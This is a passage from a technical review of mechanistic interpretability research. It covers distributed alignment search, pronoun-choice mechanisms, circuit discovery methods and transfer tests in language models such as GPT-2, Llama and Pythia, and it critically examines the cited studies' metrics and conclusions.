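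h + RᵀR(s − h)

The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, and RᵀR keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace they span. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the patched network gives the outputs the hypothesis predicts as often as possible. Researchers originally had to choose the number of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless distributed alignment search, which also learns this number.

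The search rewards the predicted output, so it may find a direction that works through a dormant pathway. Even a perfect score doesn't establish what the subspace represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", but it consisted of two smaller subspaces, one for the identity of each word. The model had represented both words there but had not yet computed the relation between them.

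The result was different for a network that takes four items and compares whether the first two match with whether the last two match. The subspaces for these two comparisons did not divide into representations of the individual items, so the network had already computed the relations. Both analyses scored 100%, and only trying to divide the subspaces revealed the difference.

### Binding, recency and stereotype in pronoun choice

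*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this search to study how models choose pronouns. In a typical passage, a technician thinks that "they" have had a bad day, and a customer feels energetic because "she" has slept deeply. The model must then complete "The technician said that … had completed the repair". Three candidate mechanisms would each produce a different answer.

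- *Group binding* connects the technician with the pronoun given in the passage, which leads to "they".
- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun, which leads to "she".
- *Stereotype* relies on an association between the occupation and a gender, which for most of the models leads to "he".

Patching is harder to use here than with the entity lists because a pair like the one with jam, ale and pie needs four possible answers, one for each mechanism and one for no effect. Trinley and colleagues use only three pronouns, so they made three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 examples each. In each dataset, two mechanisms should give the same pronoun in the passage that supplies the activation, and the third should give a different one. These are the labels in the published examples, which are all about a technician.

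| Mechanism to isolate | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | she | she | he |
| Recency | he | she | he |
| Group binding | she | he | he |

The published passages do not quite match these labels. Each passage that supplies an activation mentions only the technician and contains one pronoun, so that pronoun is both the technician's and the most recent. The different recency labels in the last two rows seem to come from the passage that receives the patch. If the examples are typical, a patch that transfers the technician's pronoun would look the same as one that transfers the most recent pronoun.

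Trinley and colleagues ran the search on six models and found subspaces for all three mechanisms in each, although some of the subspaces worked poorly. On the dataset meant to isolate group binding, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 for group binding, 0.95 for recency and 1.00 for stereotype. Such scores show only that the search could find a subspace that produces each predicted output.

### What the pronoun mixture explains

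Trinley and colleagues also fitted a mixture, this time to ten models. For each pronoun a, it predicts

logit(a) = w_G × 1{a = g} + w_R[r] × 1{a = r} + w_S[s] × 1{a = s}

where g, r and s are the pronouns predicted by group binding, recency and stereotype. They report that the mixture explains 91% to 99.5% of the models' predictions. Those figures are again similarities between probability distributions, not shares of correct predictions. They also come from patching whole activations, so they do not test the learned subspaces.

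With only three possible answers, a high similarity score is easy to reach. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 40%, "she" 50% and "they" 10%, while the formula predicts 50%, 40% and 10%. The formula gets the most likely pronoun wrong but still scores 0.99. The scores for smaller mixtures, averaged here over the ten models, show the same problem.

| Terms in the formula | Average similarity |
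|---|---|
| All three | 0.963 |
| Recency and stereotype | 0.961 |
| Group binding and stereotype | 0.947 |
| Group binding and recency | 0.943 |
| Stereotype only | 0.938 |
| Recency only | 0.937 |
| Group binding only | 0.891 |

Any one mechanism alone scores about 0.9, so the full mixture's high score is weak evidence that a model needs all three. Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype explain most of the behaviour and that group binding contributes little. In OLMo-2 13B, dropping group binding raised the score by 0.022. But the full formula could have matched the smaller one by setting the weight for group binding to zero, so the improvement must come from imperfect fitting or from differences between the fitting and test data. Other gaps of this size between the rows may not mean much either.

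Their accuracy figures for ordinary, unpatched passages also strongly suggest that group binding sometimes matters. Gemma 2-9B correctly chose "they" 81.1% of the time when the passage also mentioned someone with another pronoun. Recency cannot explain this, because the latest pronoun was different. Stereotype cannot explain it either, because without context the model preferred "he" or "she" for every occupation in the dataset. A general preference for "they" is also unlikely, since the model was right 88.7% of the time when the answer was "he" and 71.4% when it was "she". So this model, at least, must be using the pronoun that the passage gives for the technician.

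### Two or three separate mechanisms

To check whether the three subspaces were distinct, Trinley and colleagues froze each one and tested it on all three datasets. A subspace that carries one mechanism should do best on the dataset that isolates that mechanism. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show a typical contrast between recency and the other two mechanisms.

| Subspace | Recency dataset | Group-binding dataset | Stereotype dataset |
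|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Group binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The recency subspace did best on the recency dataset in all six models, but the group-binding subspace did not do best on the group-binding dataset in any of them. It tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets as the stereotype subspace, and Trinley and colleagues say that the two behave like one overlapping subspace. Their conclusion still describes three separable subspaces. The transfer results support separating recency from the other two mechanisms, but not separating group binding from stereotype.

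Trinley and colleagues explain the overlap by proposing that group binding and stereotype share a copying route, in which concept-level heads retrieve a pronoun linked to the occupation, whereas recency uses token-level heads. Ablating 11 concept-level heads in OLMo-2 1B reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 points. This shows that the concept-level heads matter, but the published example for finding them pairs a technician with "he". Because "he" is both the pronoun in the passage and the stereotypical one, the example cannot show that the heads carry stereotypes as well as bindings. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the concept-level heads did no more damage than ablating random ones.

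The overlap does not prove there is only one mechanism, either. The model could compute one pronoun from the passage and another from the stereotype in different places, then write both into the same subspace. A search at that later point would find one subspace despite the two computations. Gemma 2-9B's frequent correct use of "they" is consistent with this, since information from the passage must be able to override the stereotype somewhere in the model.

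Better pairs of passages would vary the two sources of information independently. One pair could keep "they" in both passages but change the technician to a nurse, which changes the stereotype for most of the models but not the bound pronoun. Another pair could keep the technician and change only the pronoun. If patching a subspace transferred the effect of one change but not the other, group binding and stereotype would be separable at that point in the network.

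## Circuits found on different versions of one task

Most circuit searches run on a dataset of several hundred examples and return one circuit. Researchers score every edge on every example, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and add edges from the highest average down until the circuit's faithfulness is high enough, often 80% or more. Rai and colleagues point out that no step checks whether the model processes all the examples the same way.

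An edge's score estimates how much patching the edge would change the output. A common method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the output's sensitivity to that change. A slower and usually more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over several steps between the two prompts.

Suppose a model handles 60 of 100 examples with mechanism A, 37 with B and 3 with C, and each mechanism's edges score 1 on its own examples and 0 on the others. The edges' average scores are then 0.60 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.03 for C. With a cut-off at 0.1, the search returns a circuit that contains A and B but omits C. An edge that helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the other half averages zero, so the search drops it too.

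Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching effects for individual IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small and found that an edge's effect varies greatly from one sentence to the next. One mechanism can respond more strongly to some sentences than to others, so this variation alone isn't evidence of several mechanisms.

### A circuit that does better than its model

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect object identification using sentences in which only John's name occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on two variants that also repeat Mary's name. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives her a drink, and the other also inserts "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives average logit differences over 200 sentences of each of the three kinds.

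| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's confidence drops with each mention of Mary, as Wang and colleagues also found when they tested such sentences. The circuit's performance barely drops, although the algorithm proposed for it should fail on these sentences.

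The circuit succeeds on the new sentences because of how researchers test it. In the original sentences, only "John" was repeated, so the paths that mattered for detecting repetition started at the second "John". The circuit includes those paths, and the test replaces what the same heads receive from other words with averages. On the new sentences, this removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit can then detect only the repetition of "John", so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

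One of the S-inhibition heads, head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", where S2 stands for the second mention of the subject.

A circuit is supposed to explain the model, including what the model does poorly, so a circuit that outperforms the model is faulty. Here, the choice of edges relied on an assumption about which name would be repeated. No test on the original sentences could have revealed the assumption, because it was true of all of them.

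Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new sentences. These circuits needed no new heads, only extra edges added to the original 110. For sentences that mention Mary twice, 10 more edges brought faithfulness to 0.77, which is not much closer to the ideal of 1 than the original circuit's 1.29. For sentences that mention her three times, 20 more edges brought it to just under 0.8, a large improvement. The results suggest that GPT-2 Small uses the same heads on all three kinds of sentence and applies its repetition detector to both names.

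The model must still choose which repeated name to suppress. Both the model and the enlarged circuit did better when Mary came before John in the opening clause, a difference that is hidden when results are averaged over both orders. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference partly to head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name came first.

### One circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a circuit for every prompt separately. Their method, ACC++, identifies what causes each attention head to attend where it does. Before normalisation, a head's attention from token d to token s depends on the score

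x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the two tokens' residual-stream vectors, and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ. A pair raises the score when x_d points along uₖ and x_s along vₖ.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the researchers can attribute each part of the score to a particular component. They call one component's contribution along one direction a *signal*.

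1. Start with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit.
2. For each attention head among them, rank the incoming signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to the token in question.
3. Remove signals from the top of the list until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals, and continue back towards the input.

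The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt. On IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, the circuits have 154 edges on average.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In *answer-first* prompts, the right name comes first in the opening clause ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…"), and in *answer-second* prompts it comes second. They traced a circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly, then compared the circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number that occur in either. Each element was an edge together with the direction it used. They then grouped similar circuits.

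GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wordings, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma 2-2B's circuits did not split cleanly by either name order or wording.

For GPT-2 Small, Franco and colleagues explain the split by comparing a typical circuit from each group. The same name mover head, 9.9, copies the answer in both, but it receives different signals. The typical answer-second prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads head 9.9 to "Kelly". This cue can't work on answer-first prompts because the right name is the first of the pair. The signals on those prompts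 have vaguer labels to do with parallel or repeated structures.

The account is plausible, but it depends on one typical prompt per group and on automatic labels, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. It may also be close to the original explanation, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name's position, because with only two names, steering attention away from the first is hard to distinguish from steering it towards the second. Removing the "second item" signal would be a more direct test, since it should harm performance on answer-second prompts but not on answer-first prompts.

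Pythia's sensitivity to wording seems to have a more mundane cause. Franco and colleagues compared typical circuits for "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station". Most heads matched almost one to one and received similar signals. The most noticeable difference was that head 4.5 also acted on the final "to" in the second prompt. That prompt contains "to" twice, so the model may need an extra step to tell the two apart. The wording can therefore change a circuit while the way the model finds the name stays largely the same. This comparison covers only two of the 15 wordings, but it gives a reason not to count each group of circuits as a separate mechanism.

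Translating the sentences had a similar effect. The multilingual model mGPT processed prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mostly the same components but partly different signals. The circuits for these prompts grouped first by name order, then by language within each order.

### How finely to describe a circuit

Franco and colleagues found clearer groups when they described circuits by edges and directions than when they listed only components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the level of description mattered even more. They traced 1,000 examples from each of six tasks in five models and took the top 10% of units for each example as its circuit. Units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% when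 they were individual neurons.

The recurring components weren't specific to the task, so the first number may not be evidence of one mechanism per task. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Many of the shared components were feed-forward blocks, which are large enough to contain many computations. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next. Two examples can therefore appear to share a mechanism when the circuit is made of large components but not when it is made of neurons.

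In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that wording strongly affects which edges make up a circuit. They traced circuits for individual sentences from three tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. When GPT-2 Small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, its circuits formed two groups, each covering certain sentence templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every possible wording.

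That conclusion is too strong if different edges can do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that perform the IOI task perfectly and overlap by only 4.1%. Tracing single prompts is still useful for finding candidate circuits, and *Query Circuits* (2025) extends it to arithmetic and exam questions. To show that two circuits differ in what they can explain, researchers need a *transfer test*, which evaluates a circuit found on one set of inputs on another set.

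### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues first used transfer tests to show the effect of averaging when a dataset deliberately mixes two tasks. The tasks were addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, with questions about which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on 600 examples at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new examples of each task.

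| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless for the other task, and the entity-binding circuit doesn't make up for any of addition's missing parts. But the search on mixed data returned one circuit that did well on both tasks. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism to add numbers and look up boxes.

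The mixed circuit combines edges from the addition and entity-binding circuits. Of its edges, 28% occur in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The three circuits are about the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges therefore seem unnecessary, which would explain how a second mechanism can fit into a circuit of the same size.

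The mixture does not have to be even. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. Once IOI made up 30% of the examples, the circuit found on the mixture reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone.

EAP-IG merged the mechanisms in all ten combinations of model and task pair. EAP, a cruder method, did so in seven of nine. One exception was addition with entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B, the case in the table. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition. In the other exception, the two single-task circuits already worked partly on each other's task. Ablating every edge individually, which was feasible only in GPT-2 Small, again produced a circuit that worked on both IOI and sequence completion. Circuit searches can therefore merge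 mechanisms without the merger showing in the faithfulness score, but they don't always merge them.

### Transfer between versions of a task

The more realistic worry is that a dataset for one task already contains a mixture of mechanisms, since researchers rarely mix addition with boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of their four tasks, changing the difficulty, the sentence structure or the kind of words. For instance, IOI sentences could have three names instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They found a circuit for each version and compared versions that differed in one respect.

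Let f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) be the faithfulness of version i's circuit on version j's test examples. The loss from using the wrong version's circuit is

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Some shortfall is expected by chance. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples from a version's test examples and compared the same circuit's faithfulness on both. They set the version's noise floor at the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded, typically about 0.06. They counted a transfer as failed if its shortfall was larger than both versions' noise floors. The table shows the results for 136 pairs in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

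| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. For sequence completion, circuits transferred in both directions in every pair. The researchers could test addition only in Llama 3.1 8B. No addition pair failed in both directions, and two fell short in one direction by at most 0.03, which counts as a failure only because addition scores are very stable. The model evidently does not switch to a different mechanism when the prompt is "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" instead of "20 + 40 =".

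Two-way transfer doesn't prove there is only one mechanism. If the model used the same mixture of mechanisms on every version of the task, the search on each version could return the same mixed circuit, and that circuit would transfer perfectly.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The table below gives the borrowed circuit's score, with the score of the circuit found on that version in brackets. "Item 8" means the prompt asks about the eighth of eight boxes.

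| Versions A and B | Model | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, letters | GPT-2 Small | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Names, letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Names, letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Three names, extra sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Item 1, item 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
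| Item 3, item 8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Item 4, item 8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

The pairs with names and letters are the most convincing because all three models show the failure. The letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", so the model could find candidates by looking at what followed "Person" earlier, as an induction head does. That shortcut isn't available when the answer is a name. It is a guess that the models use this shortcut, but it would explain the result.

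The last two rows are weaker evidence. Item 8's circuit scores 0.92 on item 4, so it recovers nearly all of the behaviour even though the test counts it as a failure. On item 3 it scores 0.96, which is closer to the ideal value of 1 than the 1.08 of item 3's own circuit. This also counts as a failure because the test treats higher scores as better, even above 1.

The same flaw can make a failure count as a success. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, almost double the full model's effect, and passes. The original IOI circuit would also pass on sentences that mention Mary twice, where it scores 1.29 and the circuit built for those sentences scores 0.77. Measuring how far a score is from 1, in either direction, would fix this.

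The noise floor accounts for chance differences between test examples, but not between searches. Circuits found on two halves of the same version's data have a Jaccard index of only 0.58, so an unlucky search might explain some of the smaller shortfalls.

That figure is also a useful baseline for the overlap between versions. The median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Overlap is thus a poor substitute for the transfer test. The circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers were interchangeable, even though their index was 0.36, lower than for items 4 and 8.

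### What one-way transfer leaves undecided

Nearly two thirds of the pairs transferred in only one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the circuit found on IOI sentences with three names scores 0.98 on sentences with two names, while the two-name circuit scores 0.90 on them. On sentences with three names, the three-name circuit also scores 0.98, but the two-name circuit scores only 0.57.

Rai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for three names may contain the one for two, perhaps with an extra step to rule out another name. Alternatively, they suggest that the mechanisms may be distinct but share enough parts for one circuit to work on both versions. A third possibility is that the model does exactly the same thing in both cases and the search missed part of the mechanism on the two-name sentences, for instance because backup heads hid that part's effect.

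One could remove the edges found only in the three-name circuit from the full model, then run the model on two-name sentences. If the answers get worse, the model uses those edges on both versions and the two-name circuit was incomplete. If the answers don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because backups could again be compensating for the removed edges. Patching would then be needed to test whether the shared edges carry the same information in both versions.

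Franco and colleagues found a clean split by name order in GPT-2 Small, but name order is a one-way case. The scores here come from ablating each edge individually.

| Circuit found on | Answer-first prompts | Answer-second prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first prompts | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Answer-second prompts | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The circuits found with EAP-IG show the same asymmetry. The answer-second circuit is enough for both orders, which would make sense if the "second item" signal is added to machinery that both orders use. This result is harder to explain with two entirely separate mechanisms, unless the answer-second circuit contains both.

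The position of the queried box raises a different problem, because the circuits change gradually, with no obvious point at which to separate one mechanism from another. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard index between 0.60 and 0.76, and the index falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions. Transfer weakens in a similar way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position matters most at the ends of a list, which might suggest a change of mechanism somewhere in between. The gradual decline could reflect a changing balance between several mechanisms or one mechanism that works a little differently at each position.

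### Grouping examples before the search

To compare versions of a task, researchers must guess in advance which differences matter. Rai and colleagues therefore propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which first groups examples by how the model processes them and then looks for circuits.

1. Score every edge on each example separately, without averaging.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
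3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per example and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The algorithm was given mixtures of about 1,000 examples from two to four tasks, without task labels. It formed seven groups in GPT-2 Small, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama 3.1 8B, and every group contained examples of a single task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits from IOI groups were faithful on IOI examples but had faithfulness close to zero on sequence completion, and the reverse held for the other groups. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on both tasks, so splitting the data was not enough to produce the pattern.

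Results within a task are more mixed. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples were in groups made up mostly of one version, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The groups' circuits divided clearly between the two versions in four of the seven cases and weakly in a fifth, while random groups' circuits showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the algorithm's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

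For the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues also set the algorithm to form as many groups as there were versions. The automatic rule that worked across tasks typically chose ten groups when there were only two or three versions. Using that rule to count a model's mechanisms would therefore give far too many.

A clean division into groups also does not imply different mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the algorithm separated sums of two numbers from sums of three without error, although their circuits were interchangeable. The edge patterns evidently also reflect features of the prompt that don't affect how well a circuit works. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to be checked by testing each group's circuit on the other groups' examples.

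## Different circuits that carry out the same computation

The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three differ in about half of their edges, yet each works on the other's problems. Testing how easily circuits come to differ in this way requires a task in which the inputs vary while the required computation stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses copying, and varies only how common the copied words are.

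### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt is a list of random single-token words. The list starts with five words and a target word, continues with ten unrelated words, and ends by repeating the first five. The model should then produce the target.

Except in the control condition, all the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands. The researchers defined the bands by how often a word occurs in The Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. They kept only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length, which left 703 words in each. The control, a fifth condition, mixes the bands and picks common words more often.

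The tests covered five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest was correct only 30% of the time in the rarest band and 67% in the most common, so its results are less reliable.

The search method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated ones. If this hardly changes the model's output probabilities, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The researchers used the control condition to set one threshold per model, so that all bands shared the same settings. They ran the search three times, with fresh prompts, for each of the five models in each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's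 accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits from its model left an accuracy of at most 0.44%.

### Signs of specialisation

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard index, and "rare" and "common" each combine two frequency bands.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
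|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Circuits for words in different frequency bands overlap less than circuits for words in the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also bigger. They work well on common words, while circuits for common words do worse on rare ones. One possible explanation is that rare words need extra components.

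The first reason to doubt that the two bands use separate routes is that repeated searches on the same band also give different results. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on the same band overlap by only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for searches on different bands. Nearly all of the difference between bands therefore comes from variation between searches, though someone who ran only one search per band might infer two separate routes.

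### Whether the extra edges are specialised

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the edges that occur in all five conditions the universal core. By itself, the core recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. They then added one band's own edges to the core and measured how much accuracy improved, both on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

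Edges that help every condition equally score 100%, and edges that help only their own score zero.

In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone gets about 12% of prompts right. Adding a band's edges raises accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by an average of 73.3 points on the other conditions. The transfer efficiency is therefore 73.3 / 75.6, or 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only one point.

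| Model | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97.0% |

The study defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, so it is puzzling that in all five models their gain on that condition equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit. The most likely explanation is that the test added every edge in a circuit outside the core, including edges shared with some other conditions. If so, the result means that complete circuits transfer well on average. That still counts against specialisation, but it is less striking than if edges unique to rare words had helped with common ones.

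The average also hides the uneven transfer in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits for common words get only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right. A second test, which kept only edges that occur in at least three of the five conditions, handles this better. In the four larger models, these edges closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the complete circuit. Edges found in just one or two conditions therefore add almost nothing, whichever band they come from. They are also mostly noise, since only about 1% of the edges unique to one condition turned up in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of universal edges.

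The core includes the kinds of attention heads already known to be involved in copying. Previous-token heads are over-represented in it, and in Pythia-1.4B it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target, as induction heads do.

The edges still have a small advantage on their own condition, between 1.6 and 2.9 points. This advantage nearly disappears under zero ablation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that their usual replacement values caused it. I put less weight on this check than they do, because zero ablation also reduces the larger models' circuits to near-zero accuracy, leaving little room for any advantage to show. Under mean ablation, the advantage is bigger in the three largest models, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant.

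### Swapping internal states

The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. At the best layer, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Swaps within a band worked no better, with a difference of at most 0.4 points.

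The swaps worked best at a late layer, however, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then the model may already have retrieved the answer, in which case the swap only transfers a finished answer. The swaps show that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but they are weaker evidence about how it found the answer.

The one real difference between rare and common words was that the prediction settled later for rare ones. When the researchers converted the residual stream into word probabilities after each layer, the prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the model for words in the rarest frequency band, and 61% to 72% of the way through for those in the most common. They could not explain the delay. It may only mean that the same process takes longer to produce a clear top candidate among rare words.

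### Testing edges or whole components

These comparisons depend on testing only the edges that a search selected. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B and C, and the search selects only the edge from A to B. *Edge-level* evaluation gives C A's value from the corrupted prompt. *Component-level* evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps all of A's outgoing edges because A belongs to the circuit. C then receives A's real value through an edge that the search did not select.

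Evaluating the universal core at component level instead of edge level raised its measured accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, from 12% to about 97% of prompts. The core is incomplete, however, and a complete circuit in Pythia-1.4B already scores about 88% at edge level, so it could gain at most 12 points.

Two circuits with the same components but different edges are identical under component-level evaluation, so they will appear to transfer perfectly whether or not the selected edges do.

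### A control with two known rules

A method might find no specialisation because it cannot detect it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the list and answer from a table memorised in training.

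Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. This double dissociation showed, before any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

The researchers then applied the same search and transfer tests to those six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between repeated searches. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and their transfer efficiency was −5.6%, so one rule's edges were useless for the other. The tests can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. Two mechanisms that share most of their components, as they might in a language model, would be harder to tell apart.

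### Subject and verb

In a smaller replication in the same study, a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "the dog behind the cars". A second noun comes between the subject and the verb, and one noun is singular and the other plural. The researchers again varied how common the nouns were and extracted 75 circuits.

For the three bands that could be matched for word length, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. Only Pythia-410M showed a reliable advantage, of 1.9 points, on a circuit's own band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, this time in all five models.

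Two of the apparent signs of specialisation did not reappear. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for common nouns transferred better than those for rare nouns. The lopsided transfer in the copying task was therefore probably a side effect of circuit size.

### What the tests could have missed

In the copying task, the smallest own-band advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The test could easily have missed smaller advantages.

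The circuits are also fairly coarse. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear interchangeable. A follow-up check found slight differences of this kind. A single edge can also carry different information in different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for a name mover head.

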